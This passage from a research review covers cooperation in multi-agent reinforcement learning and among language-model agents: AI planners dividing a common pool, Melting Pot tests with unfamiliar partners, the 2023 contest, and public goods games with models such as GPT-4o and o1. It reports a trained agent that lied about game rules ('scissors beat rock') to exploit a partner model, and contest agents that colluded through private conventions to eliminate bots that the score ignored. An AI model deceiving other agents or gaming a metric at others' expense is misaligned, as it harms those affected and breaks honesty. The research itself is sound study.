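| Libertarian | own contribution | 16 | 3.2 | rose |
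| Liberal egalitarian | fraction of own coins contributed | 6.4 | 6.4 | stayed flat |

The libertarian rule removes the social dilemma but preserves the inequality. The liberal egalitarian rule encourages the poorer players to contribute, but the richer player ends with 10 coins by contributing nothing and only 6.4 by contributing everything.

To find a more popular rule, the researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people had played earlier games. A simple formula predicted each simulated player's vote from its payout relative to its starting coins. The planner learned to maximise these votes. The researchers then tested its rule on new players and used the data from those games to improve the simulation. In the final tests, people played under two rules and voted for the one they wanted to play under again.

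| Alternative | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on simulated rational players | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 62.4% |

The learned rule mostly paid players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. It therefore compensated players who started with fewer coins and penalized free riders. Under the most unequal endowments, it had no reliable advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule.

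The version of the planner trained with rational players tests whether human data are necessary. It also maximised votes, but its simulated players maximised their own earnings instead of imitating people. When endowments were unequal, it paid mainly the three poorer players. The richer player soon stopped contributing, which left less to share, and even the poorer players didn't favour the rule. With equal endowments, the two versions were about equally popular.

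*Deep mechanism design* (2025) adds that with equal endowments, the learned rule paid people more than their contributions alone would justify. The extra payment probably helped them learn sooner that contributing was worthwhile.

Voting doesn't remove the designer's influence, since the researchers still chose the game, the alternatives and the formula for simulated votes. A majority can also outvote the worst-off. If each of the three agents in the first example votes for the division that gives it more, (12, 12, 8) beats both (30, 5, 1) and (10, 10, 10) by two votes to one, but the agent outvoted in the second comparison becomes the poorest. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger but consider it less serious in their game because the poorer players were in the majority. They suggest adding protection for minorities to the objective.

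### A planner for a common pool

In that game every player received new coins each round, so free riding never exhausted the resource. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2024) studied a pool that people could empty. The pool starts at its maximum of 200 units. In each round, a planner divides units from the pool among four people, who keep some and return the rest. Returned units grow by 40%. If the planner hands out all 200 units, the players have to return five sevenths of them to refill the pool. They can then keep about 57 units in total each round, or about 2,290 over 40 rounds. If they keep all 200 units in the first round, the game ends and they get nothing more.

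Simple rules for dividing the pool failed in different ways. When everyone received an equal share, free riding usually emptied the pool. When shares were proportional to what each player returned in the previous round, a player that returned nothing received nothing, so it had nothing to return and never recovered. Often only one player remained, like the lone armed agent that preserved its own part of the orchard.

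The researchers again trained a planner on networks that imitated people, this time to maximise the total amount players kept. They tested each rule on 40 groups of people.

| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | With all four players still active | Equality (1 − Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% | 5% | about 0.9 |
| Half equal, half proportional | 30% | 30% | about 0.9 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | about 0.6 |
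| Learned planner | 65% | about 36% | about 0.8 |

The planner's total was about 150% higher than the proportional rule's, which was the best of the other three. The first two rules had higher equality only because most groups ended with little to divide. The planner had no equality objective, but it needed active players to refill the pool. It often excluded free riders, usually for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. It divided units more equally when the pool was full and favoured reliable contributors when the pool was low.

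The simulated players predicted these results well, and they also predicted how people would respond to a new rule that the researchers derived from the planner's behaviour. This rule mixes equal and proportional shares, and the weight on equal shares is

$$w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}$$

where R is the number of units in the pool. The weight is 1 when the pool is full, about 0.32 at 190 units and about 0.10 at 180. Below about 169 units, a player that returned nothing is offered less than one unit, and the game then requires it to keep that amount. An excluded player can therefore rejoin only once the others have almost refilled the pool.

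With new groups of people, this simple rule produced about as much as the planner and divided it more equally. Koster and colleagues then retrained the planner on more data. The retrained planner produced more than the simple rule but was still less equal, and people strongly preferred the simple rule and called it fairer. These players would therefore not have chosen total production as the objective. However, the instructions explained how the simple rule worked but described only the planner's goal, so people may have preferred the rule partly because it was explained to them.

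### Whether players learn to exploit the rules

A planner that quickly resumes giving units to a free rider may encourage free riding. Suppose the pool is full and each player gets 50 units. If one player keeps everything while the others return five sevenths, the free rider keeps about 36 units more than each of them. The pool then drops to 150, and under the simple rule the free rider gets almost nothing. If the others continue to return five sevenths, the pool stays near 150 and the free rider remains excluded. It loses about 14 units per round of exclusion, so free riding is unprofitable if the exclusion lasts at least three rounds.

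Some of the planner's exclusions were shorter than this, and a generous offer after an exclusion makes free riding even more attractive. A patient player might learn to alternate between keeping everything and sitting out a round or two.

Like DRIVE, methods that train agents for fairness depend on honest reports. In a group of three, the agent with the highest return can raise its weight in the generalised Gini function from 1/8 to 1/2 by falsely reporting the lowest return. The other agents then learn to favour it.

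Koster and colleagues gave people more time to find such strategies. Groups played three games in a row, averaging about 27 rounds each, under either the retrained planner or the proportional rule. The group's total rose from the first game to the third under the planner and fell under the proportional rule. If some players learned to exploit the short exclusions, they didn't do so often enough to reduce the total. All the players lived in the UK or the US and played for small sums.

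## Cooperation with unfamiliar partners

A high collective return in self-play shows only that a group's members can cooperate with one another. They may depend on habits that outsiders don't share. In Cleanup, seven agents that always train together can settle on two permanent cleaners and five permanent harvesters. The harvesters never learn to clean, because other agents always did it during training. If a new group contains only harvesters, no agent cleans and no apples grow.

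Agents that have met only cooperators have had no reason to learn how to deal with a free rider, so the first one they meet may benefit from their work without contributing, as a selfish agent can among guilt-driven ones. Du and colleagues point out that an agent among strangers has to reciprocate with those willing to cooperate while resisting those that try to exploit it. It also has to adapt when the strangers follow different conventions. Language models have trouble with this too. In *CoopEval*, cooperation based on repeated play fell sharply when partners varied.

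### How Melting Pot tests agents with strangers

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, separated the game from the partners. Researchers may train a population on a game for as long as they like. The test then places some of the trained agents, called focal agents, among bots from a background population that they have never met. The focal agents can react to what they see during an episode, but their policies no longer learn. Their score is their average return, which leaves out the bots:

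$$\bar R_{\text{focal}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\ \text{focal}} R^i$$

where m is the number of focal agents. In resident scenarios, focal agents outnumber the bots, which tests whether a group's cooperation survives a few outsiders. In visitor scenarios, the bots outnumber the focal agents, which have to fit in with an existing group. A further test, called universalization, has no bots and fills every place with copies of one trained agent.

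The test draws each focal agent at random from the trained population, which penalises fixed roles. If two of seven trained agents are permanent cleaners, a random draw of seven contains no cleaner about 9% of the time and at most one about 36% of the time. This weakness does not appear in self-play when all seven agents take part in every training episode.

The designers make the bots by rewarding them for particular events, such as cleaning, and combining the learned behaviours with short scripts. Under one script, a bot cleans only while others are cleaning. The first version of Melting Pot had 21 games and more than 80 scenarios.

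### Visiting a group that takes turns

In one Cleanup scenario, three focal agents join four bots that switch between eating and cleaning every 250 steps, starting with eating. As a simplified example, suppose the orchard produces two apples per step once at least three agents have been cleaning for 100 steps, and none as soon as the cleaning stops. Agents in the orchard share the apples equally, and uneaten apples don't accumulate. Over 1,000 steps, three possible policies give these returns:

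| Policy of the focal agents | Return of each focal agent | Return of each bot |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean | 0 | 200 |
| Always eat | 200 | 0 |
| Clean while the bots eat, and eat while they clean | 333 | 200 |

Unconditional cleaners keep the bots fed but never eat. Agents that always eat lose the first 100 steps of each cleaning shift by the bots, while the river recovers. An agent that stops cleaning forever when it sees others free ride would do no better, because these bots begin by eating.

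The conditional policy also works in a scenario with four altruistic bots that almost always clean, since the focal agents can eat throughout. But in a third scenario, three free riders that never clean join four focal agents. If the focal agents cleaned only when the newcomers did, no one would have apples. To do well in all three scenarios, agents have to respond to whether the river needs cleaning, not just copy their partners.

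### The first results

Leibo and colleagues trained three learning algorithms for a billion steps per agent. Each had a selfish version, which learned from an agent's own reward, and a prosocial version, which learned from the group's average reward. The table shows the focal agents' average returns for V-MPO, the algorithm with the highest average score.

| Partners | Selfish | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|
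| **Cleanup** | | |
| Training partners | 0.0 | 188.6 |
| Copies of a single agent | 0.9 | 13.5 |
| Three free riders | 0.0 | 28.4 |
| Four altruists | 280.5 | 354.5 |
| Four turn-takers that eat first | 93.9 | 159.3 |
| **Harvest** | | |
| Training partners | 16.3 | 65.7 |
| Two aggressive overharvesters | 16.2 | 24.5 |
| Six aggressive overharvesters | 15.9 | 13.4 |

The prosocial agents' low score with copies of themselves suggests that their success in Cleanup depended on fixed roles. Their return also fell by 85% when three free riders joined. If the group had still produced as many apples, and two of the four focal agents had cleaned while the other two shared the apples equally with the free riders, the four would have averaged about 132. They averaged 28.4, so either the river became dirtier or the free riders took much more than an equal share.

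In Harvest, six overharvesters among 16 players were enough to make prosocial agents earn less than selfish ones. The selfish agents had little return to lose, since even agents acting at random earned about 30 in self-play.

Prosocial agents scored lower than selfish ones across the whole suite. However, the bots usually earned more alongside prosocial agents, and the focal score doesn't count this benefit. The score can even reward exploitation. In an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish V-MPO agents earned 21.3 when visiting unconditional cooperators, while prosocial agents earned 6.0. The designers intended agents to defect in that scenario.

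Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest also reporting the bots' average return and its equality. Their equality formula counts negative returns as zero, which keeps the score between 0 and 1 but hides losses. (They give its minimum as 0, but for m bots it is 1/m.)

In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded the suite to over 50 games and 250 scenarios. They added games in which players have different roles, and trained each baseline three times per game instead of once.

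### The contest of 2023

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan et al., 2024) describes a competition at NeurIPS 2023, a machine learning conference. The competition used Cleanup, Allelopathic Harvest, the eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma and Territory: Rooms. In Territory: Rooms, nine agents start in separate rooms, earn rewards from walls they have claimed, and can break into one another's rooms.

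The final ranked 23 teams on 51 scenarios, with 80 episodes per scenario. The organisers rescaled returns so that a score above 1 is better than the best baseline and a score below 0 is worse than the worst baseline (*Beyond the high score*, 2025). Eight teams scored above 1.

The winning entry didn't learn at all. Its developers wrote a separate set of rules for each game and refined them by watching how they performed. In Cleanup, the rules work as follows:

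1. Every focal agent goes to the west wall and lines up with the others.
2. At step 35, the two agents nearest the water become cleaners and the rest of the line become harvesters. Any focal agent that hasn't reached the wall also becomes a cleaner.
3. A cleaner leaves for the orchard if it has seen no dirt for 20 steps, or if enough other players are in the water.
4. It returns to cleaning when it is in the orchard and has seen no apples for three steps.

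These cleaners respond to the state of the river, so they can adjust whether or not the bots clean. But the line-up is a private convention that works because all the focal agents come from the same entry and follow the same script. Self-play also produces conventions of this kind. The contest tested agents with strangers, but it didn't prevent agents from the same entry from recognising each other.

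In Territory: Rooms, the winning agents used this recognition to choose whom to attack. They began with a fixed sequence of turns and beam shots, and attacked any neighbour that didn't do the same. Trivedi and colleagues show a recorded example from an unnamed entry, in which two focal agents removed the only bot nearby and then shared the territory. Since the ranking counted only focal returns, the bot's loss did not lower the team's score. High-ranking teams often left the bots with low returns, and the problem was worse among hand-written entries than among trained ones.

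Several successful teams used reinforcement learning but relied heavily on designed rewards. In Cleanup, one team rewarded recent cleaners whenever any agent ate an apple, so that agents learned where cleaning helped. Another gave every agent the group's average reward plus a bonus for removing waste. A third trained its agents on the sum of their rewards alongside a selfish player, so that they would learn to clean with a free rider present.

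The organisers concluded that they should have ranked teams on each game separately and measured the effect on everyone's welfare. The top two teams did very well in a few games and badly in others. They could still come top because the ranking used average scores, and a score in one game can go well above 1. For example, a team with scores of 3, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 averages 1.1 and beats one that scores 1.05 in every game.

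The 51 scenarios were also partly familiar to the teams, who had practised on 22 similar public ones. For ten days, teams could submit agents to 12 of the 51, see their scores and revise the agents. They never saw the code of the bots in those scenarios, but repeated scoring let them tune their agents to part of the final test.

Trivedi and colleagues think that hand-written rules did well because the games are easy to understand, and that trained agents might win in more complex ones. They still call Melting Pot unsolved and see room for improvement in most scenarios. The contest still appears to be the broadest test of how learning agents play with strangers in these games. *Beyond the high score* reanalyses its entries instead of testing new ones, and the next contest, described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025),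 moved to language-model agents.

### Training with more varied partners

Du and colleagues consider exposing agents to sufficiently diverse behaviour a core challenge in preparing them for strangers. One approach is to train an agent to respond to each of several types of partner, then have it identify a stranger's type from the stranger's actions. OPRE, one of the three algorithms in the original Melting Pot tests, is based on this idea. It did about as well as the two general-purpose algorithms in games with mixed motives, so distinguishing types brought no clear advantage there.

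Training with varied partners helped more in the two-player experiments of Weis and colleagues, where agents learned to cooperate only if they also trained with randomly chosen fixed policies. One team in the contest added pre-trained bots from the public scenarios but found that they slowed training without helping much.

### Why published results are hard to compare

*CoDreamer* (2024), which studies communication between agents, uses Melting Pot's games but leaves out the test scenarios, so it doesn't test agents with unfamiliar partners. It also replaces each agent's individual reward with the sum of all agents' rewards, which removes the social dilemma. Both changes suit its aim of measuring teamwork.

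The rules also change under the same name. Three versions of Harvest give very different incentives to leave apples alone:

| | Perolat and colleagues, 2017 | Hughes and colleagues, 2018 | Melting Pot, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| Chance of regrowth per step, one apple nearby | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Two apples nearby | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Three apples nearby | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

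In the Melting Pot version, an empty spot next to a single apple takes 1,000 steps to refill on average, which is an entire episode and ten times as long as in the 2017 version. A method that sustains the apple supply in one version may therefore fail in the other.

Using only a few training runs adds uncertainty. Suppose the true success rates in two-agent Cleanup are 60% for Wei and colleagues' combined preference and 30% for inequity aversion, as in their ten runs with a reliable beam. With one run of each method, the combined preference would come out ahead only 42% of the time. With three runs each, it would do so 65% of the time. Testing one trained population for more episodes doesn't solve this problem, because all the episodes depend on the same training run.

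Many comparisons also favour the new method because its designers tune it to the game but leave older methods with settings from elsewhere. For example, Jiang and Lu's fairness controller and DRIVE were each compared with a version of inequity aversion that used borrowed settings. Results from pairs of agents may not carry over to larger groups, since a pair has no third agent that can free ride on the other two. Many papers report total or average return but not how equally the agents share it, and Melting Pot's main score also omits this.

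Faster software can make it practical to do more training runs, use larger groups and search properly for each baseline's best settings. SocialJax, the 2025 reimplementation by Guo, Shi and colleagues, uses JAX, a programming library that can run many copies of a game at once on a graphics processor. But researchers still have to build a background population of unfamiliar partners and keep it out of training.

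### Which mechanisms have faced strangers

Few of the mechanisms for sustaining cooperation have faced partners from outside their own training, and most of those tests were narrow.

| Mechanism | Unfamiliar partners | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from the group's average reward | Melting Pot bots | large losses to free riders and overharvesters |
| Lerer and Peysakhovich's switching agent | fixed cooperators and defectors, and a new selfish learner | resisted exploitation and taught the learner to cooperate; two players |
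| Advantage Alignment | fixed cooperators and defectors | cooperated with the first and resisted the second; two players |
| Adaptive punishment | partners programmed to defect | wasted fewer fines, but could not change the partners |
| Training with partners of varied altruism | new partners | better returns in some situations |
| Koster and colleagues' learned planner | new groups of people | kept the common pool going in 65% of games |

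The planner faced the most realistic strangers, but it also had the most power over them because it controlled how much each player received. The two agents that coped with both cooperators and defectors didn't have that power, but each was tested with only one partner at a time.

The main evidence for inequity aversion, Wei and colleagues' combined preference, learned sanctions, gifts and learned reward sharing comes from agents that trained together. Adding a selfish agent that did not train with the group would be a harder test of these methods.

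A fair test of reward exchange, binding contracts and DRIVE would have to include some unfamiliar partners that refuse to join and others that join but then misreport their rewards.

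## Free riding and cooperation among language-model agents

Researchers can put a language model in a social dilemma in two ways. They can train it by reinforcement learning against other models, so that its rewards in the game change its policy, or they can take a model that is already trained, explain the rules in a prompt and record its choices. In the second case, the model can read what happened in earlier rounds, but its rewards don't update its weights. If it free rides, the cause has to be its earlier training, the prompt or the history of play.

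### Models trained against one another

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* covers the first case with three two-player games of ten rounds each. One is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the moves renamed A and B because models have probably read about the game. In another, Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls, and both can see how much each item is worth to each player. The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds messages and private information:

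1. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, and the other player values each at 1.
2. Each player sends one message.
3. Both players claim a number of coins at the same time. If the claims add up to more than ten, the players share the coins in proportion to their claims.
4. Both players see the hands and claims before the next round.

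If both players always claim every coin, each gets five coins per round. Five coins are worth 50 to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the player with the losing hand, so each player averages 27.5 if they win equally often. If the player with the losing hand instead claims nothing, the other gets 100, and both average 50. But the player with the losing hand can gain 5 by claiming every coin, which reduces the other player's return by 50.

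The researchers first used a standard policy gradient method to train each model on its own rewards as it played copies of itself. They tested Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with up to about 8 billion parameters. All of them ended up playing greedily in all three games, although they had started out more cooperative in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told each other the truth about their hands and then claimed every coin. Training agents on their own rewards similarly drives contributions to zero in the public goods game.

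In Trust-and-Split, cooperators trained on the sum of both players' rewards averaged a return of 49.9 when paired with one another. When paired with greedy agents, they earned 17.5 and the greedy agents earned 50.6, so the cooperators received about a quarter of the combined return.

### What Advantage Alignment changed

Advantage Alignment makes an agent more likely to help its partner when its own recent rewards have been better than expected. The researchers used it to train Qwen-2.5-7B with eight random seeds, and each agent played about half its training games against earlier versions of itself. The table shows average rewards per round. The cooperators and greedy agents followed fixed rules in Split No-Comm, but in Trust-and-Split they were the trained agents described above.

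| First agent, second agent | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, greedy | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Cooperator, greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment, cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment, greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Advantage Alignment agents also cooperated with each other and with constant cooperators. Against constant defectors, they lost little after the first round.

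These averages combine successful and failed training runs. In both games in the table, two of the eight seeds ended in greedy play. If those two earned what greedy agents earn, the other six averaged about 46 when playing with themselves in Trust-and-Split, close to the maximum of 50. Under the same assumption, the six no longer lead the cooperators in that game, earning about 43 to the cooperators' 44. In Split No-Comm, they still earn 131 to the cooperators' 114, so they probably did exploit unconditional cooperators there.

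The researchers then froze one agent and trained a new one to earn as much as possible against it. Against an Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger finished model set to low reasoning effort, the new agent began to earn more at its partner's expense after about 50 training steps. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and asked for fewer coins. A single run against GPT-5 nano had a similar result. An agent trained against a cooperative finished model may therefore exploit it easily.

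In tests with three seeds, every run became greedy without the Advantage Alignment term, even with earlier versions of the agents as partners. Without those earlier versions, the agents became greedy in Split No-Comm. The method also failed on another model, Olmo3 7B, which began to produce malformed text in all three runs, though the researchers hadn't adjusted the settings for it. Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

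### Finished models that can choose to punish

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested already trained language models in a public goods game adapted from an experiment with people. Seven copies of one model play for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joins a group with or without sanctions, receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute. The game multiplies each group's contributions by 1.6 and divides the result equally among its members. Members of the group with sanctions can then use tokens from a second endowment of 20 to reward or punish one another. Each token spent either gives another member 1 token or takes away 3.

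If all seven agents are in the same group, a contributed token returns about 0.23 tokens to its contributor, so an agent gains about 15.4 tokens by keeping all 20. If each of the other six then used one punishment token on that agent, it would lose 18, which is enough to deter free riding. But each punisher could keep its token by leaving the punishment to the others (second-order free riding).

In the table, free riding means contributing five tokens or fewer. Each result is an average over five runs, except those for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, which come from one run each. The last five rows show reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem before answering.

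| Model | Tokens contributed | Choices to join the sanctioning group | Free riding | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 100% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74% | 59% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 98% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 98% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 63% | 70% | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 55% | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 46% | 43% | 7% | 43.7 |
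| o1-preview | 46% | 48% | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 27% | 28% | 69% | 39.8 |

People in the original experiment contributed about 92%, and nearly all eventually joined the sanctioning group. They punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite.

Each agent would earn 52 per round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed or punished. The Llama agents contributed the most but earned less than the GPT-4o agents, probably because punishment reduced their earnings. Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total and a reward only moves a token between agents, but each punishment token destroys 4. Contributions alone would have given each Llama agent 51.2 and each o3-mini agent at high effort 47.5. Their actual earnings were lower, which implies about 1.1 punishment tokens per agent per round for Llama and 2.6 for o3-mini. The o3-mini agents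 earned less than the 40 they would have had without any contributions or punishment.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also mention GovSim, an earlier simulation in which language models take from a shared resource instead of contributing to one. Smaller models consistently used up the resource.

### Does reasoning cause free riding?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues link free riding to reasoning, but their results are mixed. As o3-mini's reasoning effort increased, its average contribution rose from 46% to 63%. They also asked every model to justify each choice in writing, so the models in the first four rows of the table reasoned in writing too. The groups differ in how companies trained the models, and reasoning is only one part of that training.

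When the researchers rewrote the rules as a story about a community project, o1-mini's rate of free riding fell from 69% to 46%, while Llama still contributed 94%. They ran each model only once with the new wording.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, varied how much a single model reasoned. In a single-round public goods game with four players and a multiplier of 2, GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When it first had to reason through 15 steps, it contributed in 33% of trials. Asking it to reconsider its first decision also reduced cooperation by more than half. However, GPT-4o wrote the reasoning steps itself, and in one published example the last step was to ensure its self-interest. The extra steps may therefore have changed the model's goal as well as how long it reasoned.

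Li and Shirado also compared models from four companies. The table shows how often each cooperated in 100 trials.

| Without reasoning, with reasoning | Public goods game | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 96, 20 | 95, 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 100, 2 | 96, 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 23, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same with extended thinking | 99, 93 | 100, 96 |

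Cooperation was lower with reasoning in every pair, but the size of the difference varied greatly. Even with extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always cooperated, while DeepSeek-V3 mostly defected even without explicit reasoning. The difference was small for Claude, which is the clearest comparison because it turns reasoning on and off in one model. In a game where a bystander could pay to punish someone who had failed to cooperate, o1 punished less often than GPT-4o (59% against 98%), but DeepSeek-R1 punished slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3.

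In repeated games, free riders earned more than their partners but reduced the group's total earnings. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents averaged 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 agents. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o. GPT-4o gradually cooperated less and o1 somewhat more, and groups with two of each settled below 50% cooperation.

Both 2025 studies used models released by early 2025. *CoopEval*, from April 2026, shows that newer models can defect without reasoning. It tested Gemini 3 Flash both with reasoning and with instructions to answer without it. Both versions defected in nearly all single-round dilemmas, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-30B. The researchers speculate that companies now train even non-reasoning models on text generated by reasoning models.

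The prompt may matter more. *CoopEval* told every model to maximise its own points, and GPT-4o free rode in about 80% of public goods games, although it had nearly always contributed in Li and Shirado's experiment. In both games, contributors get back half of what they put in, so the return on contributing can't explain the difference. But GPT-4o also reasoned step by step in *CoopEval*, so the instruction may not be the only cause.

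Huynh and colleagues isolated the effect of a stated goal in their October 2026 collective-risk game. Six copies of one model play for ten rounds, and each can contribute 0, 2 or 4 of its 40 units per round. The target is 120 units, or 20 each. If there is no risk of a catastrophe, contributing helps nobody. The researchers compared a neutral description of the game with the same description plus a statement that only the player's own final payoff mattered. The table shows the average contribution per agent.

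| Model | Neutral, no risk | Goal stated, no risk | Goal stated, 10% risk | Goal stated, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Stating the goal greatly reduced wasted contributions in three models. An experiment that doesn't state a goal therefore partly measures how each model interprets its task. The experiments with GPT-4o suggest that reasoning can reduce cooperation, but models can also free ride without reasoning, and reasoning doesn't always lead to free riding.

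### Equal shares and last-round free riding

In the collective-risk game, if the catastrophe has probability p and nobody contributes, an agent expects to keep 40(1 − p). If everyone contributes 20 and the group meets the target, each keeps 20, so meeting the target is better for the group only when p is above 1/2. Under the original prompt, four of the five models contributed about 20 at every risk above zero. Removing hints about an equal split didn't reduce any model's contribution. Human groups in an earlier experiment with the same rules did respond to risk, reaching the target in half their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

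Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna usually gave the right answer when the researchers asked them separately which choice had the higher average payoff. Yet they contributed almost the same amount whether the risk was low or high. Huynh and colleagues note that strong risk aversion could explain this. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 often kept contributing after the outcome was certain, which risk aversion can't explain. Arithmetic mistakes might, since the prompt didn't show the running total.

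If the other agents each contribute exactly an equal share, one free rider is enough to make the group miss its target. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Groups of only Qwen3-235B agents reached the target in 2% of games. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached it, but when a Qwen3-235B agent replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games.

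Suppose the risk is 90%, five agents contribute 20 each and the sixth contributes 18. The group misses the target by 2, so the sixth agent can expect to keep 2.2 and the others 2.0 each. If the sixth agent had contributed 2 more, all six would have kept 20. The free rider can therefore expect to earn more than the rest of its group, but almost 18 less than if it had contributed the full 20.

Grok 4.20, by contrast, contributed nearly everything it had, so its groups always reached the target but kept little. In mixed groups, every other model earned more than Grok. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units when it played with five Grok agents.

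Huynh and colleagues then simulated a population in which agents tend to copy models that earn more. If the whole population is one group of six, even the small lead of 0.2 in the example helps the free rider spread. Selection favoured Qwen3-235B in such populations. At 90% risk, the selected groups reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if models were chosen at random. In a population of 30, an agent that causes its group to fail also falls behind agents in other groups. At this size, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk, but still Qwen3-235B at low risk.

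### Comparing ways to sustain cooperation

The *CoopEval* researchers tested whether changes to the rules could make cooperation worthwhile for finished models that try to maximise their own points. They used four dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game, and had six models play in every combination:

- **Repeated play** keeps the same partners together. After each round, the game continues with a probability of 0.8.
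- **Reputation** changes the partners every round and shows each player its partners' recent actions. A second version also shows what those partners' earlier partners had done.
- **A mediator** makes the choice for any player that delegates to it. For example, it might cooperate if everyone delegates and defect otherwise.
- **Contracts** specify payments between players that depend on their actions.

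The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. Payoffs in the table are averaged over the four games and scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the average after simulated selection in which models with higher payoffs become more common.

| Rules | Average payoff | Lowest and highest model | After selection |
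|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.07 | −0.13 and 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.50 and 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | 0.20 and 0.40 | not tested |
| Reputation with longer chains of records | 0.23 | 0.09 and 0.32 | not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 0.24 and 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.45 and 1.14 | 1.00 |

Contracts produced the highest average payoff but also the widest gap between models. Gemini 3 Flash, run without reasoning, earned 1.14, more than it would have if everyone had cooperated without payments. GPT-4o earned 0.45 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 0.56. The models earned less in total under repeated play, but their payoffs were much more even.

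Reputation did poorly at sustaining cooperation, although the researchers prove that it could do so among rational players. All the models except the two versions of Gemini defected in at least half of their first rounds in the public goods game. Models defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, so a good record brought better treatment than a bad one. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet, and longer records made the results worse.

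Scores were nearly perfect after selection because models with lower payoffs became less common, not because any model learned to cooperate. With a mediator, for example, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate. The average payoff was 0.70 when all six models were equally common, and reached 1.00 only after selection had reduced the share of models that did badly.
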